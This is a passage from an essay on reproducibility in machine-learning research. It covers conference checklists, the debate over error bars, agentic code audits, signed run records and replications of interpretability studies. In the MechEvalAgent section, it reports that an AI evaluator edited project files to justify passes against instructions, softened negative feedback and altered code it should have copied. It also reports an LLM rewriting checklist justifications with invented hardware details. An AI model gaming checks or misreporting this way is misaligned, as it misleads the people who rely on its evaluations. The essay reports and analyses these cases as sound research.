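Length is a crude test of a justification's quality, however, and Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that a short one can be adequate. "We used greedy decoding and report no variation across prompts" is ten words, and it is more informative than many longer answers would be.

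In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors contradicted themselves by answering No to a general question and then Yes to a more specific one that depended on it. For example, some said they had not used or created any scientific artefacts, such as code or data, and then said they had documented them. The rate was only 2.8% for the questions on computational experiments, which matter most here. Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form disable the specific questions after a general No, which would prevent these contradictions.

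Jinnath and Zhao compared the checklist answers with one another but did not systematically check them against the papers. Such a check is possible because the checklists point to particular sections of the papers, and they have released the data for it.

### The NeurIPS 2024 checklist assistant

In 2024, NeurIPS tried another way to improve checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It took the paper's text and the authors' answer and justification for one question at a time, and returned comments and a score. Volunteers used it 234 times on 184 papers before submitting them.

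The assistant recommended improvements on at least 8 of the 15 questions in every checklist, and on 12 or more in over half of them. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys both before and after using it, 70% found it useful, fewer than had expected to, and 70% planned to make changes. In 52 written comments on problems, 20 authors said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. One reported that it had treated a discussion of interpretability as a sign of research on human subjects.

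Authors then changed mostly the checklist. Of the 35 who described planned changes, 14 meant to improve their justifications and 6 to add details about experiments, data or compute, while at most two mentioned standard errors. In 40 cases, authors ran the same paper through the assistant again. They had changed at least one justification in 39 of these cases and at least one answer in 22, and more than half of the revised justifications had at least doubled in length. Three authors had changed their answer on error bars from No to Yes.

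A longer justification can be no better than a shorter one. When Goldberg and colleagues had a second language model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers, the scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described hardware that did not appear in the paper, or gave a placeholder address for the code.

Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so a new assistant would probably make fewer mistakes, but better accuracy would not make up for the missing control group. The participants were volunteers, and some would have revised their papers before the deadline anyway.

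### Checking the answers against the code

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) comes closest to comparing checklist answers with reproduced results. It covers 36 papers accepted at STAI-X, a 2026 conference. Each paper's authors filled in a row for every experimental table and figure, giving the command that produced it, the expected output, and whether the submitted code could reproduce it fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then tried to follow these instructions, and human reviewers approved any request from the agent before it went to the authors.

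The 36 papers contained 133 tables and figures, and the reviewers raised 20 issues in ten of the papers. Missing code accounted for 14 of the issues, nine of them in a single paper. Its authors acknowledged that several scripts they had listed as available were missing, then supplied them and corrected the checklist.

All ten teams updated their code. They had a strong incentive to do so, because STAI-X would not publish a paper with an unresolved issue. The number of false answers remains unknown. Fully reproducing 68 of the 133 results would have taken more time or computing power than the audit allowed.

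Dong and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which the agent audited the ten papers with issues again, three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones, while all other material stayed the same. The agent flagged something for the authors to clarify or repair in 68 of 117 assessments with the completed checklists and 84 of 117 with the blank ones. Some of the difference came from useful information in the completed checklists, such as explanations of why the agent could reproduce only part of a result.

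Fewer requests do not always mean fewer errors, though. For one table, the authors' checklist directed the agent to saved results, and it looked no further in any of the three runs. With a blank checklist, in one run the agent traced the numbers back to the code that generated the data and found a different threshold from the one in the paper. In a circuit study, a mistake like that could change which components the authors report. The comparison measures how a completed checklist affects the checking of a finished paper, but not whether filling it in improved the authors' work.

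### Reproduced results and interpretability papers

A conference could isolate a checklist's effect on the work itself by showing a random half of its authors the full checklist and the other half a much shorter one, then having people who don't know which version each author saw try to reproduce a sample of papers from each group. None of the studies reported here did this. Goldberg and colleagues call for randomised experiments, but on language-model assistants.

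In 2019, NeurIPS had most of what it needed to measure the effect of checklists. It collected one from every author, and volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 accepted papers. But Pineau and colleagues found that most of the volunteers' reports could not easily be reduced to a single score. Their open questions include how accurate authors' checklist answers were and how the checklist affected the final paper.

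None of these studies reports separate results for interpretability papers either. Magnusson and colleagues knew each submission's track, but the one track they discuss covers linguistic theories, cognitive modelling and psycholinguistics. Authors in that track answered N/A to 33.7% of the items, 14.6 percentage points more than authors overall.

The closest evidence on inference-only studies comes from authors who trained no models. Authors marked every hyperparameter question N/A in 22.0% of all submissions. Some authors whose reviewers found the checklist unhelpful explained that they had not trained a model or had taken their settings from earlier work.

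Researchers running a patching study could easily do the same and never mention that they tried several thresholds. A reminder works only if researchers recognise that it applies to them.

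## The case against required checklists and error bars

In July 2025, the computer scientist Ben Recht learned about the NeurIPS checklist through reviewers on social media who were dismayed that submissions lacked proper error bars. He wrote a blog post against the checklist.

Recht's first complaint is that nobody tested the checklist. The program chairs called it experimental in 2021, but they had no control group, and Recht couldn't find a preregistration plan (a data analysis plan made public before a study begins). The chairs also hoped their successors would keep improving the checklist. Recht thinks committees improve checklists mainly by making them longer, and by his count this one had doubled to 3,800 words in four years.

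He doesn't much mind the original one-line question about error bars. He agrees that it is good to check whether results vary wildly between runs, since many machine-learning methods involve randomness. He objects to the guidance NeurIPS added in 2024 on how authors calculated the bars and which distribution they assumed. He asks who benefits from his handling the normal approximation correctly when he has run his code ten times.

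Recht concludes that statistics is a set of arbitrary rules for approving things. In *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (2025), he describes the statistical rules of clinical trials as policies that officials fix before anyone collects data, and he wants people to appreciate how useful such rules are for governing. A drug regulator needs a rule because it has to approve or refuse. But in the blog post, he writes that nobody has explained whether or why the NeurIPS rules improve the 30,000 submitted papers.

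A paper can't fail question 7 the way a drug can fail its trial, because authors may answer No and reviewers normally can't reject the paper for that. The question is therefore pointless as a rule for approval. But the chairs said in 2021 that they wanted authors to document gaps, and the question can serve that purpose without a pass mark.

Recht also argues that today's small test sets make error bars less important, contrary to what he had heard. AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use to test language models, has 15 questions. He says you can read the answers to that many, and if a machine solves even one question, that is interesting regardless of the standard error.

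Finally, he finds it absurd that NeurIPS regulates error bars in such detail but leaves releasing code optional. He blames the companies that write many of the papers and don't want to release their code. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, because error bars are optional too, and authors who report none don't have to disclose a normal approximation.

### The replies from Hullman and Gelman

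Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, responded eight days later in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. The post recommends an article by the statistician Weijie Su on what statistics can do for language models, and Hullman wonders only in passing why some researchers dismiss such work. She made her main argument in a comment below the post, where she wrote that authors test a method in a few settings and then present it as better in general. If better reporting of uncertainty isn't part of the answer, she asked, "what's the alternative advice for toning down the hype?"

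She also complained about error bars that readers can't interpret because authors don't explain them. Her complaint partly answers Recht's question about whom the guidance helps, since a reader who mistakes a standard error for a 95% interval will misjudge how certain a result is. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* says any error bars are better than averages alone, but criticizes developers for almost always plotting standard errors.

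An anonymous commenter gave Hullman a better counterargument than anything in Recht's post. The commenter argued that overgeneralising is a systematic error, while error bars measure only sampling error. If the 15 templates in the IOI study are unusually easy, for instance, the average will be too high however many prompts the researchers draw, and a small error bar will make the result look more certain than it is.

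Recht endorsed this point four days later in *metascience of pull requests* (2025), where he also answered Hullman's question. The only mandate he wants is stronger norms of openness in code, data and models. In his view, a modern machine-learning paper is an advertisement for a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Other researchers can try the code and decide whether to adopt it, so they don't need 90 pages of robustness checks.

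The idea behind this is "frictionless reproducibility". In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) traces it to shared data, shared code and competitive challenges, and credits this combination with the rapid progress of machine learning.

The statistician Andrew Gelman took a middle position in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (August 2025). He shares Recht's reluctance to tell researchers what to do. He values preregistration, for example, but wouldn't require it. He writes that checklists can be useful, depending on what is in them, and that compulsory ones should meet a higher standard. He thinks the NeurIPS checklist is far too detailed, "a nightmare of bureaucratic red tape".

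But Gelman doesn't accept that a bad checklist discredits statistics. His own objection is that the guidance dwells on significance and error bars, when statistics covers much more. He also mocks its reference to a 96% interval, because a two-sigma range under a normal distribution covers 95.4%.

In a comment on Gelman's post, Hullman complained that Recht had made her a straw man by implying that she wanted more NeurIPS-style statistics. So none of the three was defending the checklist's statistical guidance as it stood, but they disagreed about what should replace it.

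### What reading the answers can settle

In interpretability, reading the model's answers works best for a claim that something can happen. Suppose researchers overwrite the output of one attention head on one prompt, and GPT-2 small switches from "Mary" to "John". The change is plain to see, and a standard error would add nothing because the claim covers only that prompt. The researchers should still overwrite other heads to show that this one in particular matters, but that comparison guards against systematic error, which a standard error doesn't measure.

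Reading the outputs also reveals problems that an average hides. On the IOI task, ten minutes of reading would probably show whether GPT-2 small prefers a third word to both names, which no error bar on the success rate would show.

Reading individual results helps much less when the claim is about an average effect over prompts. A reader can check whether an answer to a maths problem is right, but looking at a column of patching effects such as −0.3 and 1.1 shows only that they vary, not whether their average differs from zero. For example, overwriting a head might lower the logit difference by 0.3 on average over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is then 0.2, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the head may have no average effect on prompts of this kind.

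Comparing two methods is harder still, even with 15 test cases. Suppose a new method for finding circuits succeeds on 11 and an old one on 9. Reading the cases shows that the methods disagree on six, of which the new method wins four and the old one two. That is worth knowing, but if each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur more than two-thirds of the time. Recht's claim that nobody needs statistics for 15 questions is therefore wrong for this comparison.

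Error bars also don't make every comparison fair. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) describes a labmate who spent three months trying to improve on min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next token. The min-p paper had been the 18th highest-scoring submission at ICLR 2025. The labmate found that he could make almost any such method look best if he didn't control for hyperparameter tuning. Researchers comparing ways of finding circuits could do the same by trying eight thresholds for their own method and one for its rival, and an error bar on the winning score wouldn't reveal the unequal tuning.

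Recht's mandate would do more about unequal tuning, since other researchers could rerun the comparison fairly. If they had the result for each prompt, they could also calculate a missing standard error themselves. But every reader would then have to do a calculation that the authors could have done with one line of code.

Competition exposes weak methods only if someone wants to test them. Anyone who trains a model with a new optimizer tests it, but a wrong claim about attention heads in GPT-2 small doesn't break anyone's program. Interpretability researchers can share code and data as easily as anyone, but competition is probably a poorer check on their claims than on methods elsewhere in machine learning.

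Requiring open models would change less, because outside researchers who use activation patching already work mostly on models with public weights. The requirement would affect company researchers who study their employers' private models.

### The missing trial

Without a trial, nobody knows how much the checklist helps, but that doesn't show it is useless. Recht's own proposal to make openness compulsory has the same weakness, because he cites no trial of it either. His evidence is that machine learning flourished while its researchers shared code and ignored classical statistics. It might have flourished anyway because of faster processors and heavy funding.

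*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence, though not from a trial. It used a language model to check 52,328 empirical papers from five conferences for seven items, including open code, hardware and experimental setup. If checklists worked, these items should have spread faster after a conference introduced a checklist (or, at ICLR, an optional statement). This happened in 15 of the 35 combinations of item and conference, which is no better than chance. Only the reporting of hardware details accelerated at all five conferences.

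This is evidence against the claim that checklists improve documentation, but it isn't conclusive. At NeurIPS, reporting of five of the seven items did start to rise faster, although NeurIPS also introduced its code policy in the same year. Coakley and colleagues couldn't rule out that authors choose conferences partly by their requirements. Error bars weren't among the seven items, so the study didn't measure the part of the checklist that Recht dislikes most.

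The lack of a trial matters more when a conference requires the checklist than when it only recommends it. If the form takes an hour, filling it in for 30,000 submissions takes 30,000 hours, and a conference that requires it should have some reason to expect a benefit. Question 7 adds almost no work when the result is an average over prompts, so even a modest chance of helping readers justifies asking for the standard error. The case is weaker for a whole circuit search, because the bootstrap takes a lot of compute.

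### When a Yes replaces a check

A checklist could also do harm if people trust a ticked box more than they should. Keita and Homan point out that someone who fabricated results could still fill in the NeurIPS form.

Honest authors can also fill in a checklist without much thought. Those who answer Yes on the ACL form have to cite the relevant section of their paper, and Jinnath and Zhao found that many cite the same few sections repeatedly. They divided the number of section references in each checklist by the number of different sections cited. The median was 2.25, and 132 main-track checklists scored above 4. In the worst case, the authors gave more than 40 references to fewer than five sections.

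Jinnath and Zhao call this a lazy exercise, which seems a bit harsh, because a short paper may well describe its data, settings and statistics in one place. A worse sign is that some authors answered Yes to the question about potential risks but cited a limitations section that covered only technical details, a mismatch that a reviewer has to open the paper to notice.

Even complete and truthful checklist answers leave a lot out. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists 22 concerns about how researchers evaluate their systems and compares them with the NeurIPS and ACL checklists. The NeurIPS checklist covers six, the ACL checklist covers eight, and 14 appear on neither.

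In an inference-only study, several identical runs can produce an error bar of zero, which a hurried reader may mistake for certainty about the finding itself. It is unclear how often readers make this kind of mistake, though checklists with every item marked "Yes" don't seem to have swayed reviewers at the language conferences.

### The dispute in 2026

Hullman has since become more sceptical of required checks. Her position paper, *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), is about AI tools that screen submissions, but much of it also applies to checklists that authors fill in. When a conference rewards what it can detect, authors put more effort into that and less into things that are harder to detect, such as better theory or measuring the right quantity. She calls this "rigor signaling" in a blog post about the paper (*Treating AI review like the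 contentious policy design problem it is*, 2026). For example, a circuit researcher could narrow the error bar by adding 10,000 prompts from the same templates, even though writing new templates would be a harder test of the claim.

Hullman distinguishes integrity checks from quality filters. An integrity check tests whether a paper is what it is presented as, for instance whether its citations are real and its code and data reproduce the stated results. A quality filter judges how good the research is from signs such as statistical significance or robustness.

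The value of a check depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Hullman used a model fitted to psychology studies to calculate the value of two checks, statistical significance and the result of an exact replication. Neither helped identify which results had the right direction of effect, but both helped judge the size of the effect relative to the noise. She therefore wants anyone who proposes a check to specify what it measures, which decision it should inform and how authors might adapt to it.

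The guidance under question 7 doesn't go that far, but a patching study could. It could state that a reviewer may use the standard error over prompts to challenge a claim about the average effect, but not to accept a claim about English sentences in general.

Recht argues in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* (2026) that every added rule makes reviewing more mechanical, and so easier to hand over to a language model. He was writing after ICML rejected papers by reviewers who had broken its rules on using language models. The same objection applies to checklists, because in the NeurIPS 2024 experiment a language model raised the scores on most questions just by rewriting the justifications.

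Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, offer another answer to Hullman's question about alternatives. They accept that reviewers will sometimes let misleading papers through, and want conferences to publish corrections. That would suit interpretability because few people otherwise have a reason to recheck a published circuit, but each correction would still take somebody's time.

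Recht and Hullman now largely agree about code. Recht would make openness the only requirement, and Hullman thinks a paper fails a basic standard if its results don't reproduce from its own code and data. She also thinks current AI systems are well suited to spotting submissions that lack the materials needed to test this.

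## The case for running the code instead of asking about it

Authors fill in a checklist based on what they believe their code does, and they can be wrong. Suppose a researcher cuts the list of prompts to 20 while debugging and forgets to restore it. The paper will describe an average over the full set, and the authors will in good faith give checklist answers that match the paper. A reviewer who compares the two won't find the mistake, so somebody has to run the code, or at least read it.

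Sharing code does not ensure that it runs. Keita and Homan cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues (2023) of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four security conferences. Only 40% came with code or similar material, and 44% of that material ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. The conferences had committees to evaluate such material, but this brought no statistically significant improvement in how much authors provided or how well it worked.

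### Rerunning 30 interpretability projects

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system of several AI agents that runs the code of interpretability projects. The agents, based on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, read a project's plan, code, data and report. They judge whether the conclusions match the evidence (coherence), whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the finding holds on a new model or new data (generalisability).

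To judge reproducibility, one agent runs the code block by block and looks for errors. Another repeats the experiment in a fresh session, using the plan and the code but not the report, so that it can't copy the expected answer. A third agent compares the new results with the original ones and allows a difference of up to 5%.

Bai and colleagues applied the system to 30 projects. In ten of them, an AI research agent had redone known work, including the IOI study. In another ten, it had explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were repositories that human researchers had released with their papers. Three of the authors also evaluated the projects using the same checklists, one author per project.

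Over 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. The three people found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that they had missed. Across all checklist items, it agreed with them more than 80% of the time.

That agreement rate slightly overstates how closely the person and the system agreed, because most items passed and a shared pass counts as agreement. Their lists of failures overlap much less. Of the 138 failures on either list, 67 are on both (a Jaccard index of 0.49), so an author would have received rather different criticism from each.

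Some of the 51 extra failures were serious. In a project on how a model recognises unanswerable questions, switching off the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components. The system reported this, but the human evaluator noted only that the justification was insufficient.

Other extra failures mattered less. On the checklist item about redundant code, the system marked projects down for copying a block where a reusable function would have done, but the human evaluators mostly didn't mind. They agreed with the system on this item in only 30–40% of projects, so it could account for about 20 of the 51 extra failures. The total is also uncertain, because an appendix gives averages per project that add up to about 137 failures found only by the system, and Bai and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

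Human evaluators also caught errors. In a project on multilingual instructions, one noticed that the report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across the whole task, when the figure came from a single translation task.

Bai and colleagues tested whether running the code mattered by restricting the system in two ways. One version was given only the final report, and the other was given all the files but couldn't run anything. Agreement with the human evaluators fell to about 45% on average, and both versions failed projects too often. This is partly due to the design, since an evaluator that can't run code has no good way to pass an item about whether the code runs. The comparison still suggests that an AI reviewer that only reads would give authors many false alarms.

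### What counted as a failure

The 90% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a project counted if it failed just one of about ten items, and those items included redundant or irrelevant code as well as wrong results. Many failures were loading and set-up errors, which the research agent had often fixed a few blocks later in its own projects.

Bai and colleagues also used a strict pass rule: they ran every evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed all three. Suppose a sound project has a 3% chance of wrongly failing any one item in any one run. If these errors are independent, its chance of at least one failure over ten items and three runs is 60%. A 3% error rate would fit their finding that all three runs agreed more than 90% of the time on most items. When they instead failed an item only if at least two runs failed it, more items passed, and agreement with the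 human evaluators rose to 89.4%.

The items on code quality failed 60% of the time on average, so chance doesn't explain everything. But an AI agent produced two-thirds of the sample, so the headline figure is a poor estimate for published research.

More than 90% of the 30 projects had a reproducibility failure. That is at least 28 projects, so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories had one too. The human-written projects passed 78.9% of checklist items on average, compared with 75.0% and 75.7% for the two groups of agent-written projects. The biggest difference was in statistics, where six of the ten human-written projects passed the item on uncertainty and none of the 20 agent-written projects did.

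Two of the human-written repositories show how much the failures differ. One accompanied a paper on removing concepts from language models and lacked the code for two analyses that the paper reported. The other contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of an unclosed bracket. Neither failure involved a rerun that produced a different number. The bracket would take a minute to fix, but checking the missing analyses would require writing their code again.

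MechEvalAgent also scores by checklist, and its item on uncertainty is almost the same as question 7 on the NeurIPS form. Bai and colleagues disagree with NeurIPS about who should answer the questions. They used yes-or-no items so that they could compare the system with people, and they mention that it found even more problems without a list.

An AI agent can bias the evaluation, though. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change, which mostly solved the problem. They also noticed that it tended to avoid giving negative feedback and sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly.

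### A correlation of 0.66 that came out as 0.72

One agent-written project was about how GPT-2 completes three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". The research agent found a circuit and reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as a measure of its quality. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment and found an overlapping circuit, but measured a correlation of 0.72, about 9% higher and outside the 5% tolerance. The same discrepancy appeared in all three evaluations.

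The cause was a single line in the research agent's code that limited the correlation to the first 20 examples, which the agent's report did not mention. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. The project's human evaluator found nothing wrong.

Rerunning the original script would probably have returned 0.66 again, without revealing that the description was wrong. The mismatch was discovered because the second agent worked from the description.

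The two numbers don't really conflict. If each example contributed one pair of values, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.66 on 20 examples, and 0.72 is well inside it. Bai and colleagues are right to object to the undisclosed subset, but a fixed tolerance of 5% is a poor test of whether two results agree. It is far too strict for 20 examples and could be too loose for 100,000. If the research agent had reported the interval and the number of examples, a reader could have seen that it used only 20 examples and how imprecise the result was.

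### Tying a number to a run

Keita and Homan are more worried about dishonest authors. They want conferences to require results that are "nonrepudiable", meaning that authors can't later alter or deny what their computation produced. Their program, K-Veritas, works like this:

1. The author puts the words "kveritas run" in front of the usual command.
2. While the script runs, the program records everything it prints and measures the use of the processor and memory every second. It also computes a hash of each source file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
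3. At the end, the program condenses the whole record into one hash of 64 characters and sends only that to an independent server. The server signs it with a key that the author never has.
4. Anyone can check the signature later. If the author has changed a number in the record, the check fails.

Keita and Homan state the guarantee as a bound on the probability that a false record passes:

$$\Pr\left[\text{Verify}(R^*, \sigma^*) = 1 \;\text{and}\; R^* \neq R\right] \leq \varepsilon_{\text{sig}} + \varepsilon_{\text{hash}}$$

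Here $R$ is the true record of the run, $R^*$ is the record the author presents and $\sigma^*$ is its signature. The two terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding a different record with the same hash, both practically zero. The bound assumes that the author hasn't tampered with the computer that produces the record, and it doesn't show whether the script measured the right thing.

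For the IOI study, a signed record would show that a particular version of the code printed 3.56. It would also show how many times the authors had run the program under observation, because the server logs every run, including those that fail or are interrupted. This would expose a team that ran its script eight times with different thresholds and published one result. But if a team tried all eight thresholds inside a single script, the record would show only one run.

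The extra work for authors is small, according to Keita and Homan, who compare it to adding a logging library but give no measurements. The larger burden falls on an independent organisation, which has to run the servers and protect the keys. They estimate that moving from voluntary use to a requirement would take three to eight years. In October 2026 their public registry held 43 records.

The program can't detect runs that authors carry out without it, or false readings from an operating system the author has modified. It may also miss a script that does plenty of real computation and then prints numbers its author chose. Measuring hardware activity helps catch crude fakes, but it helps less when a run is short. For one 1.8-second evaluation in the registry, the report states that there were too few measurements to judge. Many patching experiments on a model as small as GPT-2 are also short,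 so this check is likely to be weakest for the studies that need the least compute.

K-Veritas would have signed the correlation of 0.66 without objection, since the script really did produce it.

### Replications at NeurIPS and TMLR

A third option is to reward people for redoing each other's work. Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018, inviting researchers to reproduce published results. It is an official track at NeurIPS 2026. In NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, the organisers write that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. They also concede that such studies do badly when judged on novelty, the field's usual standard, which is why they wanted a proper venue for them.

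A paper for the NeurIPS reproducibility track must first pass review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year. The track's committee then checks only whether the paper fits the track. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, the papers count as TMLR publications and don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The call covers claims published since 2025, so a new replication of the IOI study would apparently be ineligible. Even for reproducibility papers, NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code but doesn't require it.

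TMLR published several interpretability replications before the track existed. Three of them, all from 2025, replicate an inference-only study by Ortu and colleagues (2024). Maria Heuss of the University of Amsterdam co-wrote all three, and a course at that university builds its curriculum around the challenge. The three replications are therefore less independent than replications by unrelated groups would be.

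Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small and the larger Pythia 6.9B prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Apple", which is true, or copy "Google" from the first sentence. They wanted to know which components determine which answer the model gives.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, started from the published code. The code was spread over several branches, many scripts needed significant changes, and some contained errors that led to different results. After repairing it, they largely confirmed the main findings in both models: attention heads matter more than MLP blocks, and a few heads in the later layers largely determine the outcome.

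Dotsinski and colleagues also found that the prompts didn't match their description. Ortu and colleagues had said they kept only prompts that the model completes correctly when the misleading first sentence is removed. GPT-2 small correctly completed only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts this way, and Pythia 9,137. The main findings held when Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly, but no reader could have spotted the problem from the paper. If Ortu and colleagues believed their description, they could have sincerely answered Yes to any checklist question about data selection.

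New analyses weakened the original finding more than the rerun did. Ortu and colleagues had reported that multiplying certain attention weights in two heads by five raised GPT-2 small's share of true answers from 4% to 50%. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found that the change made true answers the majority in only three categories. Two of these, vehicles and computers, made up over half of the dataset. Most prompts in those two categories were about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually began with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". In all the other categories, the model still mostly copied the false answer.

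The standard error, half a percentage point for a share near 50% on 10,000 prompts, would not have warned anyone about this.

Changing the prompt also had a large effect. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer about half the time without any intervention. The corresponding interventions on the most influential heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

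*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues, 2025) also confirmed the main claims about where the competition takes place in GPT-2. But reproducing the measurements did not settle what the important heads do. Ortu and colleagues described some of them as recalling facts, whereas Wiegman and colleagues think they regulate copying, making false information less likely to be copied and true information more likely.

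In *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the study with two others on how attention heads handle facts that contradict the prompt. TMLR (2025) gave its reproducibility certification to this paper and the one by Wiegman and colleagues.

### Reviewing after publication

Many useful corrections are too small for a journal article. Someone who noticed only that half of a paper's prompts failed its stated filter might mention it in a forum or chat server, where few later readers of the paper would find it. Lan and colleagues, who started from the two contradictory peer-reviewed studies, want the field to have a shared platform where researchers could post reproductions, negative results, partial results and comments at any time, and others could respond or continue the work.

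Lan and colleagues expect guidelines to grow out of these discussions. Anyone could propose one, and the community would debate it by linking to experiments. Their early examples include testing a method on a random model, where it should no longer produce a convincing explanation, and repeating activation patching with several kinds of prompts. They also want software that traces each claim to its assumptions and warns people following the claim if an assumption is refuted.

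They warn that these guidelines could create "a false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist", and want the rules to be minimal, open to revision and treated as only one consideration among several. Bai and colleagues likewise concede that a pass from MechEvalAgent doesn't guarantee good research, though a failure identifies something specific to fix.

The plan's weakness is that it needs many volunteers, and Lan and colleagues haven't recruited them yet. They admit that checking small parts of other people's papers brings little prestige. To address this, they propose public profiles that list each person's reviews and contributions, like those on Stack Overflow. The Amsterdam course may offer a better incentive, since its students presumably get credit for the work.

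### Cost, closed models and flawed code

Running the code for every submission would take a lot of time. Bai and colleagues' human evaluators averaged 2.2 hours per project and 3.35 hours per human-written repository. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, so at the slower rate people would need about 72,000 hours to check them all. MechEvalAgent took about an hour per human-written repository, and a conference can buy computing time more easily than it can find reviewers. The conference could also check only accepted papers, or only the main result of each.

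A real replication takes longer. Dotsinski and colleagues used 57 hours of computing for their final results and another 40.5 for tests and failed runs, in addition to the time they spent repairing code. For inference-only studies, the repairs are often the harder part, and common tools could reduce them. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that covers the usual steps of an interpretability study, from loading the model to evaluating the result, and uses it to reproduce two established studies. A shared framework should reduce the time researchers spend getting models to load, but it won't prevent mistakes in the analysis.

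Closed models are a harder problem because outsiders can't patch them, so signed records are most useful here. K-Veritas doesn't send data or code to the server, and authors can withhold files while still recording their hashes. For companies with secrets to protect, Keita and Homan propose a minimal version that discloses only the final results, times, software versions and random seeds. A company could use it to show that a run took place and produced the published number. Outsiders would still have to trust that the hidden code measured what the paper claims.

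The most serious objection is that code can repeat a bad analysis. Anyone who reruns Ortu and colleagues' experiment on the original prompts, including those about Honda Aviators, should see roughly the same jump from 4% to 50%. Keita and Homan accept this limit, writing that "a poorly controlled experiment with real, verified numbers is still a poor experiment".

MechEvalAgent also tests findings on new data, but its standard is low. The agent may try up to three times to find suitable data, and one successful example is enough to pass. Ortu and colleagues' two heads could pass with a single new prompt about a car. Dotsinski and colleagues found the weakness by sorting thousands of prompts by topic, an analysis that was not in the original study.

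## Whether greedy decoding makes a result repeatable

Some researchers who run a trained model leave out error bars because they believe the score is exact. The weights are fixed and greedy decoding makes no random draws, so they expect the same prompt always to give the same answer.

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) make this argument in the NeurIPS checklist for *PatchBench*, which compares methods that alter a model's activations to make it refuse harmful requests. They answer No to question 7 because their results are "deterministic benchmark measurements rather than averages over stochastic training runs". They regard the scores as exact for that set of prompts because the prompts, decoding and automatic scorer were all fixed. They add that the variation that matters for their claims is between models, methods and kinds of prompt, which they report.

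Other papers make the same argument more briefly. *AttnDiff* (2026), which identifies language models by their attention patterns, also answers No, on the grounds that the results are deterministic "with no standard deviation observed". Outside interpretability, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) cites "deterministic or near-deterministic" decoding and 9,142 test items per model. *Fusion Steering* (2025), which changes activations to make answers more accurate, makes the stronger claim that greedy decoding "guarantees a single, reproducible output" for each prompt and setting.

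These examples are not a survey, and other interpretability researchers do report error estimates. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) give average circuit sizes with standard errors in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. For *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) trained no model but could compare training seeds because the Pythia developers had released nine versions of each model size that differ only in their seed.

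A score that repeats exactly on 50 prompts may still not hold for other prompts, because the 50 are only a sample. Several teams have tested whether the score does repeat exactly under greedy decoding, which depends on the arithmetic.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, a format called floating point. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, explains the consequences with a decimal version that keeps three digits. In that format, the sum of 1,230, 4 and 4 depends on where you start:

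$$(1230 + 4) + 4 \;\rightarrow\; 1230 + 4 \;\rightarrow\; 1230$$

$$1230 + (4 + 4) \;\rightarrow\; 1230 + 8 \;\rightarrow\; 1240$$

In the first line, each 4 is rounded away. In the second, the two 4s together are just large enough to change the rounded result. Neither order can give the exact answer, 1,238. Real formats keep more digits but behave the same way. When He added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, the sums took 102 different values.

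A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single activation, and rounding can differ at many of those steps. How much this matters depends on the number format. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, 23 of them for the binary digits after the leading 1. The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16, which save memory, use only 10 and 7 bits for those digits. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a program that stores its logits in BF16 must round a logit of 20.06 to either 20 or 20.125.

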